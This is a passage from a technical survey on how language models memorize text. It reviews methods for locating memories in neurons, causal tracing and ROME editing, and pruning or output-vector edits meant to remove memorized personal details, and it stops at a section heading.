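If memorized natural text is harder to separate from general language ability than memorized random text, experiments with random strings or wrong labels may overstate how separable memorization is in language models. For example, Doshi and colleagues found a clean division between memorizing and generalizing neurons, but the memorized data were random answers to sums.

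How entangled a memorized example is with general ability probably depends on how much it has in common with the rest of the data. That would explain why Bernstein and colleagues found that noise images were easier to separate from ordinary photographs than mislabeled images were. Wrong labels can also be entangled with general ability. Du and colleagues found that models reused intermediate reasoning steps to give memorized wrong answers.

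Dankers's 2025 thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, extends the layer experiments of Dankers and Titov on text classifiers. It similarly argues that there may be no sharp division between weights that store wrong labels and weights that perform the task. When the bottom six layers came from a model trained on correct labels, the activations of mislabeled texts still shifted slightly in the higher layers, but not enough to change the answer. An edit can therefore correct the output while traces of the memory remain. Dankers also cautions that wrong labels are a simplified form of memorization, and that a model may need to memorize real texts for other reasons, such as sarcasm.

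Results from one kind of canary may not apply to another. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that how strongly a model memorizes a canary can depend on its placement, its spacing, and the other canaries around it, even when the number of repetitions stays the same.

Natural text can cause the opposite error, because a model may produce a text exactly without having memorized it. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a language model had memorized and removed every exact copy from the training data of a new model. Given the first 25 tokens, the new model still completed a significant fraction of them word for word. Near copies may have remained in the data, but general prediction probably accounts for some of these completions. Making a model unable to produce such a text would necessarily harm its general ability, so a study that counts the text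 as memorized will overstate entanglement.

### Edits that stop recitation at modest cost

Several edits come close to stopping recitation with little damage to general language ability, which no edit should be able to do if recitation depended entirely on that ability. They include the curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues and the changes that Menta and colleagues made to attention in late layers. Eichin and colleagues used a tiny deletion to stop Pythia-1B from reciting. Their result is the hardest to reconcile with strong entanglement because the sequences were mostly natural language.

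One reply is that these experiments mostly tested whether a model could continue a fixed prefix exactly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, for instance, counts a text as suppressed once the model no longer reproduces it from its opening tokens. A small error is enough to prevent an exact match, and the stress tests show that a different prompt may still recover the text.

Another possibility is that recitation has a separate trigger but otherwise relies on general language mechanisms. Deleting the trigger would then stop recitation with little change to the model and leave most of what it had learned about the text in place. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) instead describes verbatim memories as spread across many triggers that are entangled with general abilities. This is hard to reconcile with recitation stopping after so few weights are deleted. The same paper proposes studying attention separately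 for each form of memorization, which might explain some of the conflicting results.

Evidence from training also suggests that a model can be fluent without reciting memorized text. *Apertus* (2025) trained language models with 8 and 70 billion weights using Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to predict them from that text. It inserted books from Project Gutenberg into the training data up to 128 times. Neither model showed signs of verbatim memorization, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, and their output remained coherent.

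These models' overlap with the text stayed at its baseline level, though they should have reproduced much of the text if general language ability could easily fill the gaps between remembered tokens. Huang and colleagues claimed that better models memorize more, but they limited this claim to current training procedures, and this result supports that limit.

### Measuring the degree of entanglement

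Entanglement is probably a matter of degree, since reuse scores differ between layers and some kinds of text are easier to remove than others. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure it, mostly for concepts and facts rather than verbatim text.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimates an entanglement coefficient for each concept in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The coefficient is 0.27 for castles and between 0.77 and 0.89 for horses, dogs, cats and bears. According to the paper's theorem, concepts with higher coefficients should be harder to remove reliably while keeping related ones.

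*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) uses the connections between facts in a language model to predict what will leak after unlearning, with an AUC of up to 0.834. But the correlation between entanglement and the model's behavior reversed with a different unlearning method, so the measure partly reflects the method used.

Measures of how hard a text is to remove can also conflict. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rates a text as harder to unlearn if its probability changes little when the weights shift slightly. The loss on memorized examples tends to curve sharply as the weights change, so this measure should rate them as easy to unlearn. Yet *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) cites evidence that highly memorized examples are harder to remove.

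Twin models could give a more direct measure of entanglement for verbatim text. Suppose the loss on a passage is 0.1 in the memorizing model and 3 in the control model. A successful edit should raise it to about 3 on every prompt that leads to the passage. Any increase in the loss on other text would then be damage from the removal. If a successful edit did almost no damage, the passage could not have been strongly entangled with general language ability. Heavy damage would be weaker evidence, because a better method might still separate the two.

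## Do localization methods find the right neurons?

The views above rest largely on methods that pick out particular layers, heads, neurons or weights. Nobody knows where a memory is in an ordinary trained model, so these methods' results can't be checked against a known answer. Comparing two methods only shows whether they agree, and in image generators two pruning methods often gave different locations for the same picture. If a search turns up thousands of neurons, the memory may be distributed, or the search may be imprecise.

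Chang and colleagues built two tests to deal with this problem. In INJ (for "injection"), they put a new text into neurons they choose, then check whether a localization method can find those neurons. In DEL (for "deletion"), they take text that a model memorized in ordinary training, ablate the neurons a method selects, and measure what the model forgets.

### The two tests

The texts for INJ are 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models come from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and had no training data from 2021 or later. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and chose a random 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons. They trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had learned the sentence almost perfectly. A localization method then selects a fixed share of the neurons in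 each layer, and its score is

recall = (injected neurons that the method selected) / (all injected neurons)

For DEL, the researchers collected 505 sequences that each of two Pythia models had memorized and 105 that GPT2-XL had memorized. The Pythia sequences have a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. For one sequence at a time, they ablated the selected neurons in every layer except the first, where ablation damaged all memorized text. They then counted how many suffix tokens the model still predicted when given the correct earlier tokens at each step. An ideal method would make the model forget only the target sequence, so they made the same count for all the other memorized sequences and measured perplexity on ordinary text.

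### Five ways to score a neuron

Zero-Out ablates one neuron at a time and measures the damage:

score = (loss on the suffix without the neuron) − (loss with it)

This takes about 8.5 hours for one sequence in Pythia-6.9B, so Chang and colleagues ran it only on smaller models.

The Activations method takes about 0.3 seconds. It measures the size of a neuron's contribution to its layer's output, whether or not that contribution helps:

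score = average over the suffix of |hᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output vector.

Integrated gradients resembles the score for knowledge neurons, but scales all the activations in a layer together:

score = hᵢ × ∫₀¹ Pᵢ′(αh) dα

Pᵢ′(αh) is the rate at which the probability of the correct token changes with neuron i's activation when the whole layer is scaled to a fraction α of its normal activation. The scores in a layer add up to the total change in probability as the layer goes from zero to its normal activation. The method takes about 43 minutes per sequence.

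The other two methods come from network pruning. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. It freezes the model's weights and trains the masks to minimize

loss on the suffix + λ × (sum of all the masks)

The second term pushes masks toward zero, so a neuron should keep a high mask only if the suffix depends on it. The final mask is the neuron's score. Computing the scores takes about 12 seconds. However, many masks end up between 0 and 1, while ablation either leaves a neuron on or switches it off.

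Hard Concrete reduces this mismatch by drawing the masks at random during training, in a way that favors values of exactly 0 or 1. Each draw starts with a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

σ([log(u / (1 − u)) + log mᵢ] / β)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a small β pushes the result toward 0 or 1. The method then stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Training takes about a minute and adjusts mᵢ, which controls how often the neuron stays on. The neuron's score is σ(log mᵢ).

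The methods differ on the earlier toy network, in which neurons A and B back each other up. Zero-Out underrates both neurons because it tests them separately. Integrated gradients gives them equal credit. Hard Concrete trains all the masks together, so it can detect the damage from losing both neurons, but it might keep A and discard B because one is enough.

### Results

The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B when each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. In INJ, the text was in 0.1% of the neurons.

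| Method | INJ: recall | DEL: target tokens lost | DEL: tokens lost from other memorized texts | DEL: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7% | 14.7% | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3% | 4.9% | 0.37 |
| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

In Pythia-2.8B, Zero-Out had a recall of 26.6% and removed 25.9% of the target tokens, slightly less than integrated gradients on both measures.

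A localization method can have high recall and still select many wrong neurons. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 MLP neurons, or 524,288 in total, and the injected sentence occupies 0.1% of them, or about 524. When Hard Concrete selected 0.5% of each layer, or about 2,620 neurons, its recall was 82.3%. It found about 431 of the 524, whereas random selection would find two or three, but the other 2,190 or so neurons it selected were wrong. When it could select only 0.1% of each layer, the same number of neurons as the sentence occupies, its recall was 46.4%, so more than half of its choices were wrong.

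Chang and colleagues say the two tests rank the methods in the same order, but in this model Activations did much better than integrated gradients on INJ and worse at deleting the target in DEL. Storing a whole sentence in very few output vectors may make those vectors longer, and the Activations score includes their length as a factor. Activations may therefore be detecting a side effect of the injection.

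In DEL, the model still predicted about 42% of the target tokens after the neurons Hard Concrete identified were removed. Some of those tokens were probably predictable without memorization, since in the twin-model experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. The 57.7% figure may therefore understate how complete the deletion was.

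The damage to other memorized texts is a more serious problem. These texts lost an average of 14.7% of their tokens, or about 7 out of 48, while perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.52 from about 15.2. Many of the selected neurons therefore seem to help recite memorized text in general. Integrated gradients did less damage to other memorized texts, but it also removed less of the target. When Hard Concrete selected only 0.1% of the neurons, it removed 29.2% of the target tokens and 3.8% of the tokens in other memorized texts. In this model, that made it about as selective as integrated gradients for a similar amount of forgetting. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients was still more selective.

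Texts damaged by the same ablation were often related. In GPT2-XL, ablating the neurons for one mailing address also damaged recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete found a small set of neurons involved in both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may be imprecise or that the model may share neurons between related texts, but DEL can't distinguish these explanations.

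They also compared ablating about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT2-XL, about six per layer, with ablating 300 in a single layer. The spread-out ablation removed much more of the target text, except when the single layer was at the bottom of the model, where ablation also damaged other memorized texts. This is some evidence against storage in one layer. But the 300th-ranked neuron in one layer is likely to matter less than the top six in another, so spreading the ablation would probably work better in most cases.

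### Weaknesses of the tests

Forced injection may not resemble ordinary memorization. Chang and colleagues stored each sentence in randomly chosen neurons, whereas ordinary training can change any weight and might favor certain layers. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also point out that INJ trains the chosen weights on the new sentence without mixing in ordinary text.

INJ also defines the right answer narrowly, because it counts only the injected neurons as correct. If an injected sentence contains "also known as", the model could already predict "as" with neurons that the experimenters left unchanged. The recitation needs those neurons, but INJ counts selecting them as a mistake. Some injected neurons may contribute nothing, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfect method might not reach 100%.

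In the test, the methods were biased toward lower layers when they ranked all the model's neurons together instead of layer by layer. They gave neurons in those layers higher scores and selected hardly any in the upper layers. Hard Concrete's recall in Pythia-6.9B fell from 82.3% to 55.8%. The experimenters had chosen the target neurons at random across all layers, so this preference was an error. The bias is a reason to be cautious about claims that models recite text mainly through their lower layers, although most of the studies behind those claims used other methods.

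Both tests cover only MLP neurons, while *Guess or Recall?* analyzed only attention, because attention links the prefix to the suffix. Neither approach can show how a memory is divided between MLP neurons and attention.

Finally, DEL measures which neurons the model needs, so a relay used by only one text would look exactly like a store.

### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing

Another way to check a location is to edit it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, then tried to rewrite facts there. Causal tracing, the patching method introduced earlier, adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores saved activations. Meng and colleagues restored one vector at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

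Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

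They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats an MLP layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" as the key k and finds an output v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

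The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps limit changes to other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase and colleagues asked whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. In GPT-J, the tracing result hardly helped to predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits that model, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

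ROME scored above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation in success for causal tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with three other editing procedures and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, never more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the task copied causal tracing by training the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject.

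Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. If so, a successful edit at the traced layer doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there, because an edit elsewhere might have worked too. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a running model carries information, which is a different question from where to change the weights.

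Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a similar argument about truthfulness, a general behavior rather than a memory. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. A simple edit made the model more truthful when applied to those heads but usually did little when applied to random ones. When they trained the best possible edit for each set, however, random heads often worked just as well, so the simple edit's results were not good evidence that the chosen heads were special. They also tested 24 random heads individually, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as the best edit to the whole model's attention.

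This objection applies less to ablation, because switching off a neuron gives an experimenter much less freedom than training new weights. Chang and colleagues used ablation in DEL partly for that reason. The objection does apply to sparse fine-tuning of high-gradient weights.

### Replies to the objection

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but blame the method, which they argue favors components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. To find where the model looks up an athlete's sport, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the sport quickly became readable. They then edited the MLPs in those layers.

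These edits held up better. After an edit, Guo and colleagues retrained each model on the correct sports for half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The model recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts, compared with up to 63% when causal tracing had chosen the components. The new answers also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues had mostly measured whether an edit worked immediately, so both results can be right. Editing the lookup layers had only a small advantage, though, when the task was to change the model's answer for every athlete in one sport.

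Studies from 2026 give mixed results for causal tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits work better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers, an easy baseline, on four of five measures, but only slightly on most of them.

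*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that how well localization methods identify where to edit depends on the model. Masked diffusion models fill in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Causal tracing, gradients and ablation mostly located fact recall in the same places in these models. Across layers, the correlation between causal tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a wide range of layers. Agreement between localization methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they have found the best place to edit.

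The location a method finds can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with a prompt that mentioned a city, and to layer 20 with one about an iconic structure. The important components can change as training continues. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on locations found before an update, and finds that gradient-based methods are the best at predicting which components will matter afterward.

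### Editing when the location is known

None of these experiments can show whether knowing a memory's true location would help, because nobody knew the location. Boglioni and colleagues created models in which the memories' locations were known. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

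They then applied several methods for removing the details of three groups and checked which weights had changed. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen weight from those groups has a higher score for targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, got 0.515, even though it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. Two methods that choose where to edit in advance did no better. Choosing whole layers or modules puts them at a disadvantage when the target weights are scattered everywhere, but they were no more precise within the parts they chose.

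Boglioni and colleagues also gave the correct weights to a simple gradient method, which scored 0.915. The method removed the email addresses at least as well as the others and preserved more of the details the model was supposed to keep. After further training on other people's details, its model leaked the fewest of the removed addresses, although SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking phone and driver's license numbers.

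An accurate location can therefore improve an edit, even if causal tracing rarely provides one. But these models are unusually well suited to such edits, because the details to remove and the details to keep were trained into separate weights. In an ordinary model, the same weights might hold both.

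## Does editing or pruning remove a memorized sequence?

Researchers have tried to remove memorized text from ordinary models without knowing where it is stored. Their methods range from deleting over a hundred million weights to rewriting the output of a few neurons. A removal succeeds only if the model keeps its other abilities and no longer produces the text, even with different prompts or decoding methods.

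An edit that stops a model from leaking memorized text in response to one prompt may not work for another. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) tested GRACE, a method that stores a corrected activation for a particular prompt, on email addresses that GPT-J had memorized. With the 200-token prompts used for the edit, the number of leaked addresses fell from 537 to 7. With only the last 50 tokens of those prompts, it fell from 353 to 313.

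### Deleting weights with a learned mask

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, introduced BalancedSubnet, which gives every weight a score and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. It leaves the other weights alone and adjusts only the scores, to minimize

w × (loss on ordinary text) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorized text)

where w is between 0.5 and 0.9. Switching a weight on or off has no useful gradient, so the method treats the switch as smooth when it updates the scores.

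One study compared BalancedSubnet with 16 other methods on small models trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text. The training data included planted sequences, some with random errors and others that repeated one token after a trigger. Three regularization methods, which act during training, mostly failed, and none of them stopped the Wikipedia models from memorizing without ruining the models.

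Fine-tuning gave better results than BalancedSubnet, a pruning method, but Sakarvadia and colleagues rejected it because it took an hour, compared with 93 seconds for BalancedSubnet. After five more passes through ordinary text, a four-layer Wikipedia model reproduced none of the sequences that contained random errors, and its perplexity fell from 56.9 to 51.7. BalancedSubnet removed all the trigger sequences from the Wikipedia model but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The five pruning methods that switch off whole neurons removed none.

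The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B on texts the model had memorized in ordinary training.

| Method | Texts still recited | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 27.0 | 58 seconds |
| Greedy gradient search | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Learned mask without the ordinary-text term | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
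| BalancedSubnet | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

BalancedSubnet had the best balance of forgetting and perplexity, but Sakarvadia and colleagues chose its result from up to 72 combinations of settings, compared with 18 for Hard Concrete and one for the greedy search. They also tested whether the model still reproduced the sequences only by greedy decoding from the original prefix. The comparison with the curvature edit showed that memorized texts not on BalancedSubnet's list mostly survive.

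### Switching off privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that hold personal details in a BERT model they had trained on employee emails from the energy company Enron. They studied 20 phone numbers that the model had memorized. They scored neurons much as Dai and colleagues had scored knowledge neurons, but used the probability of the whole phone number instead of a single token. They then zeroed the 200 neurons that ranked highest across the phone numbers.

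They measured leakage by exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the real one)

The edit lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78. Each one-point drop doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the numbers the model rates most likely first, so an attacker would typically need about 60 times as many guesses after the edit. The edit took 2.4% of the time needed to train BERT on the emails, and perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

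However, switching off random neurons achieved more than half of this reduction. The edit also worked poorly with new prompts. Exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with "Contact me at", the wording in the training data, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 with "My phone number is". When Wu and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 phone numbers at once, the edit took almost 18 hours and lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

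Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained Hard Concrete masks to choose which neurons to switch off in GPT-Neo. The training alternated between making personal details less likely and keeping ordinary text likely, with a penalty on the number of neurons switched off. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, accuracy on details from the Enron emails fell from 52.2% to 17.7%, while accuracy on other text fell from 67.1% to 63.2%. On a collection of court cases, removing nearly all the memorized details required switching off about 3.5% of the neurons, but accuracy on other text began to fall at 2%.

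These neurons seem to be associated with a type of information more than with a particular person. The neurons for one set of dates largely overlapped with those for another set of dates, but less with those for names. In one example, the edited model wrote "the" where the original had written witnesses' names. An edit like this may stop a leak by making the model worse at producing names in general.

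Wu and colleagues found about 80% of their privacy neurons in the upper layers of BERT, while Chen and colleagues found theirs spread almost evenly across GPT-Neo's layers. The two studies used different models and search methods, and either could explain the difference.

### Overwriting personal details

Private Memorization Editing, the method that Ruzzetti and colleagues developed, replaces a memorized detail with a harmless one, such as "mail@domain.com". It first finds a final activation that makes the model produce the replacement. It then divides this target among the layers according to how much each layer contributed to the original output, and changes every MLP layer's output matrix by

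(V* − V₀)K*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K* contains the layer's activations at the ends of the memorized prompts, V₀ contains its current outputs for them, and V* contains the new outputs. K₀ contains activations from Wikipedia text, which help limit the effect on ordinary text, as in ROME.

Editing all the email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses that GPT-J had leaked reduced the number of leaks across three prompt lengths from 2,179 to 5. The paper gives a starting total of 2,655, which appears to count one group of email addresses twice. Leaks from prompts that only named or described the owner fell from 114 to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.88 to 10.89. The method was less successful on web addresses in GPT-Neo 1.3B, where 16 of 75 still leaked with 200-token prompts.

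The edit needs only one extra pass through the model to measure how much each layer contributes to each detail, but it requires the original training text. Ruzzetti and colleagues left testing many extraction attempts per detail to future work. Their formula gives each prompt a new output but does not ensure that the old address is gone from the weights.

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) instead tries to remove the model's tendency to produce particular tokens. It targets the two rarest tokens in each detail, because an attacker needs all the tokens to recover it. In each layer that strongly favors a target token, REVS selects highly active neurons whose output vectors also favor that token. It multiplies each neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix to get a score for every token, lowers the target token's score, and converts the scores back into a vector.

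The REVS paper tested its method on memorized email and web addresses in Llama 3 8B, and on invented social security numbers that the model had been trained to memorize. The rank score below is the rank of the less likely target token, capped at 100, so a score of 100 means the token is outside the model's top 100 predictions.

| Details removed | Average rank score | Other details of the same kind still recited |
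|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2% |
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7% |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9% |

Removing 50 web addresses stopped the model from reciting more than two-thirds of the others. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than half a point in all three cases, so a general test can miss this kind of damage. Ashuach and colleagues also tried to recover the removed tokens by applying the logit lens to every layer, and report that REVS resisted such attacks better than six other methods.

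### Changing what a neuron writes

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, also edit output vectors, but make far fewer changes. Silencing neuron i sets its activation hᵢ to zero, which removes its entire contribution, hᵢvᵢ. Output Vector Editing (OVE) changes the output vector vᵢ and leaves the way hᵢ is computed unchanged. The neuron can then keep most of its effect on other tokens while pushing less toward the memorized token, or even against it.

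OVE finds neurons in two stages:

1. It multiplies each MLP layer's output by the model's final matrix and divides the memorized token's score by the highest score of any token. It keeps up to five layers where this ratio is above 0.2.
2. In each of these layers, it picks the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream after that layer. It then discards any neuron whose output vector doesn't rank the memorized token among its 50 highest or 50 lowest.

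Ideally, an edit would change the score a neuron gives to one token t by an amount δ and leave its scores for all other tokens alone. This is generally impossible, because an output vector in the language model OLMo-7B has 4,096 numbers but affects the scores of about 50,000 tokens. OVE uses least squares to find the change that comes closest:

Δv = δ(UUᵀ)⁻¹uₜ

OVE aims to reverse a neuron's contribution to a token's score and make it 20 times as strong. If the original contribution is 1, the target is −20, so the requested change δ is −21. The score actually changes by only c × δ, where c = uₜᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹uₜ is between 0 and 1, U is the final matrix, and uₜ is its column for token t. The new contribution is therefore 1 − 21c. When c is 0.2, this equals −3.2, and the neuron lowers the token's score. When c is 0.03, it equals 0.37, and the neuron still raises the score.

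OVE's choice of target token in the suffix therefore matters. For each position, except those with common words or punctuation, OVE estimates how much the edit would reduce the push toward the token and divides this by the size of the weight change. It edits the position with the highest ratio, recalculates the ratios on the edited model, and repeats until it has made five updates. Each update changes one neuron's output vector.

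### How much text survives output vector editing

To find memorized text, Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data for 20-token passages that the model predicted well when given the correct preceding text at every step. They found 6,831 candidates, but the model closely reproduced only 634 of them when it wrote the whole passage from the prefix. Tests that supply the correct earlier tokens can therefore greatly overstate how much a model recites.

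A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts closely matched it. One attempt used greedy decoding, 15 used random sampling, and five came from beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once. Of the 634 passages, 24.45% were recoverable after OVE, which made five updates per passage, and 32.02% after REVS, which made 376. With greedy decoding alone, REVS looked slightly better, with 12.6% recoverable compared with 14.5% for OVE. With 76 attempts on each of 100 passages, the share recovered rose to 29% for OVE and 42% for REVS.

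OVE's advantage in this comparison came from its choice of positions. When it edited only the first eligible position, as Hakimi and colleagues' version of REVS did, 63.6% of passages were recoverable. The original REVS targets the two rarest tokens, so the comparison is not quite a test of the published method. The team had also used 240 of the 634 passages while developing OVE.

The advantage didn't carry over to other models, as the shares of recoverable passages show.

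| Model | OVE, up to 5 updates | OVE, up to 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% |

The formula for c may partly explain the poor results in the two smallest models. A neuron's push changes direction only when c is above about 0.048. The average of c over the vocabulary is the length of an output vector divided by the number of tokens, which is about 0.08 in OLMo-7B but only 0.04 in OLMo-1B and 0.02 in SmolLM-360M. In Llama 2, removing a single passage with REVS lowered accuracy on factual questions by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

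### Damage to other text

Editing one passage in OLMo-7B changed scores on general tests by less than 0.4 points, but it made the model worse at predicting the same tokens in other text. Such an edit works partly by making certain tokens harder to produce anywhere. When the original model had correctly predicted a targeted token in another context, OVE made the prediction wrong 19.31% of the time with five updates and 53.34% with 20, while REVS did so 4.06% of the time. In one example, the edited model could no longer follow "Mishcon" with "de" in the name of a law firm.

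The damage can also build up over successive edits. Hakimi and colleagues made 100 edits to one model in sequence, in three different orders. After 50 edits with five updates each, the model had stopped reciting 92% of the edited passages under greedy decoding, and its perplexity had risen from 16.6 to about 17.9. After 100 edits, 3.7% of the passages were recoverable, but perplexity had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order. REVS left 26% recoverable and raised perplexity by at most 2.6.

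After 100 edits, OVE had moved the weights about four times as far from their original values as REVS had, even though OVE made far fewer updates. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of the size of an edit.

### What remains after an edit

When text survives an edit, the model may have another copy of it, another route to the same copy, or enough general knowledge to rebuild it. Rebuilding is plausible for a common legal phrase but not for a phone number. Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on the Enron emails with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model learns from any one example. The exposure of phone numbers was 3.12 in that model, compared with 9.78 in the edited model. General knowledge of the emails can't explain the difference, so the edited model must still have contained information about the specific phone numbers.

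Additional routes to a memorized sequence are also likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) identifies some neurons associated with leaks in every language tested and others associated with only one language. If those neurons do what the paper suggests, switching off only the English-specific ones could leave a detail available to someone who asks in another language. The prompt stress tests by Huang and colleagues also suggest additional routes, but when a new prompt succeeds, we can't tell whether it used a second route or reached a second copy.

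Memorized text can also stay in the weights even when tests don't reveal it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked complex sequences that appeared only once in the training data of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. Many sequences that a model couldn't reproduce at one checkpoint were reproduced at a later one, without further training on them. Adding random noise to the weights could also make a model reproduce sequences again. The researchers removed repeats that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens, but shorter or inexact copies could have refreshed some memories during training. Such copies can't explain the noise result, because adding noise gives the model no new text. Duan and colleagues studied training rather than editing, but their results suggest that a model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text is gone.

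Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorization in the activations by training probes to distinguish memorized texts from similar texts that the model had not memorized. In a small transformer that had learned nine secrets, MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once, lowered the average probability of recall from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe was still 100% accurate. They also trained the model to imitate one that had never learned the secrets. It stopped recalling them, but the probe was still 92.2% accurate, compared with at most 66.1% on the model that had never learned them.

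The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. In Pythia-70M, the probe scored 93% before unlearning and 86% to 93% after four unlearning methods. But with so few texts, the best probe across several layers could score nearly 93% even with shuffled labels. An untrained copy of Pythia-70M also produced more than half of the average signal that Rupa and Andy attribute to memorization, so part of that signal comes from the texts or the architecture.

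The paper's own method trains the model to remove the difference that the probe detects. The original subtitle was "Erasing the Cross-Sequence Memorization Signature Below Chance", but accuracy below chance doesn't mean erasure, according to the current version. For example, a new probe got every text wrong in Pythia-70M's last layer, so reversing its answers would make them all right.

A signal that a probe detects in a model's activations may indicate only that a text is familiar, without containing its words. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer's activations, most of the signal in that layer disappeared, but the model kept reciting the text. Recovering the text is better evidence that an edit left it in place. Rupa and Andy cite studies in which unlearned content returned after further training on harmless data, or after researchers stored the weights with fewer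 bits.

### What success and failure reveal about storage

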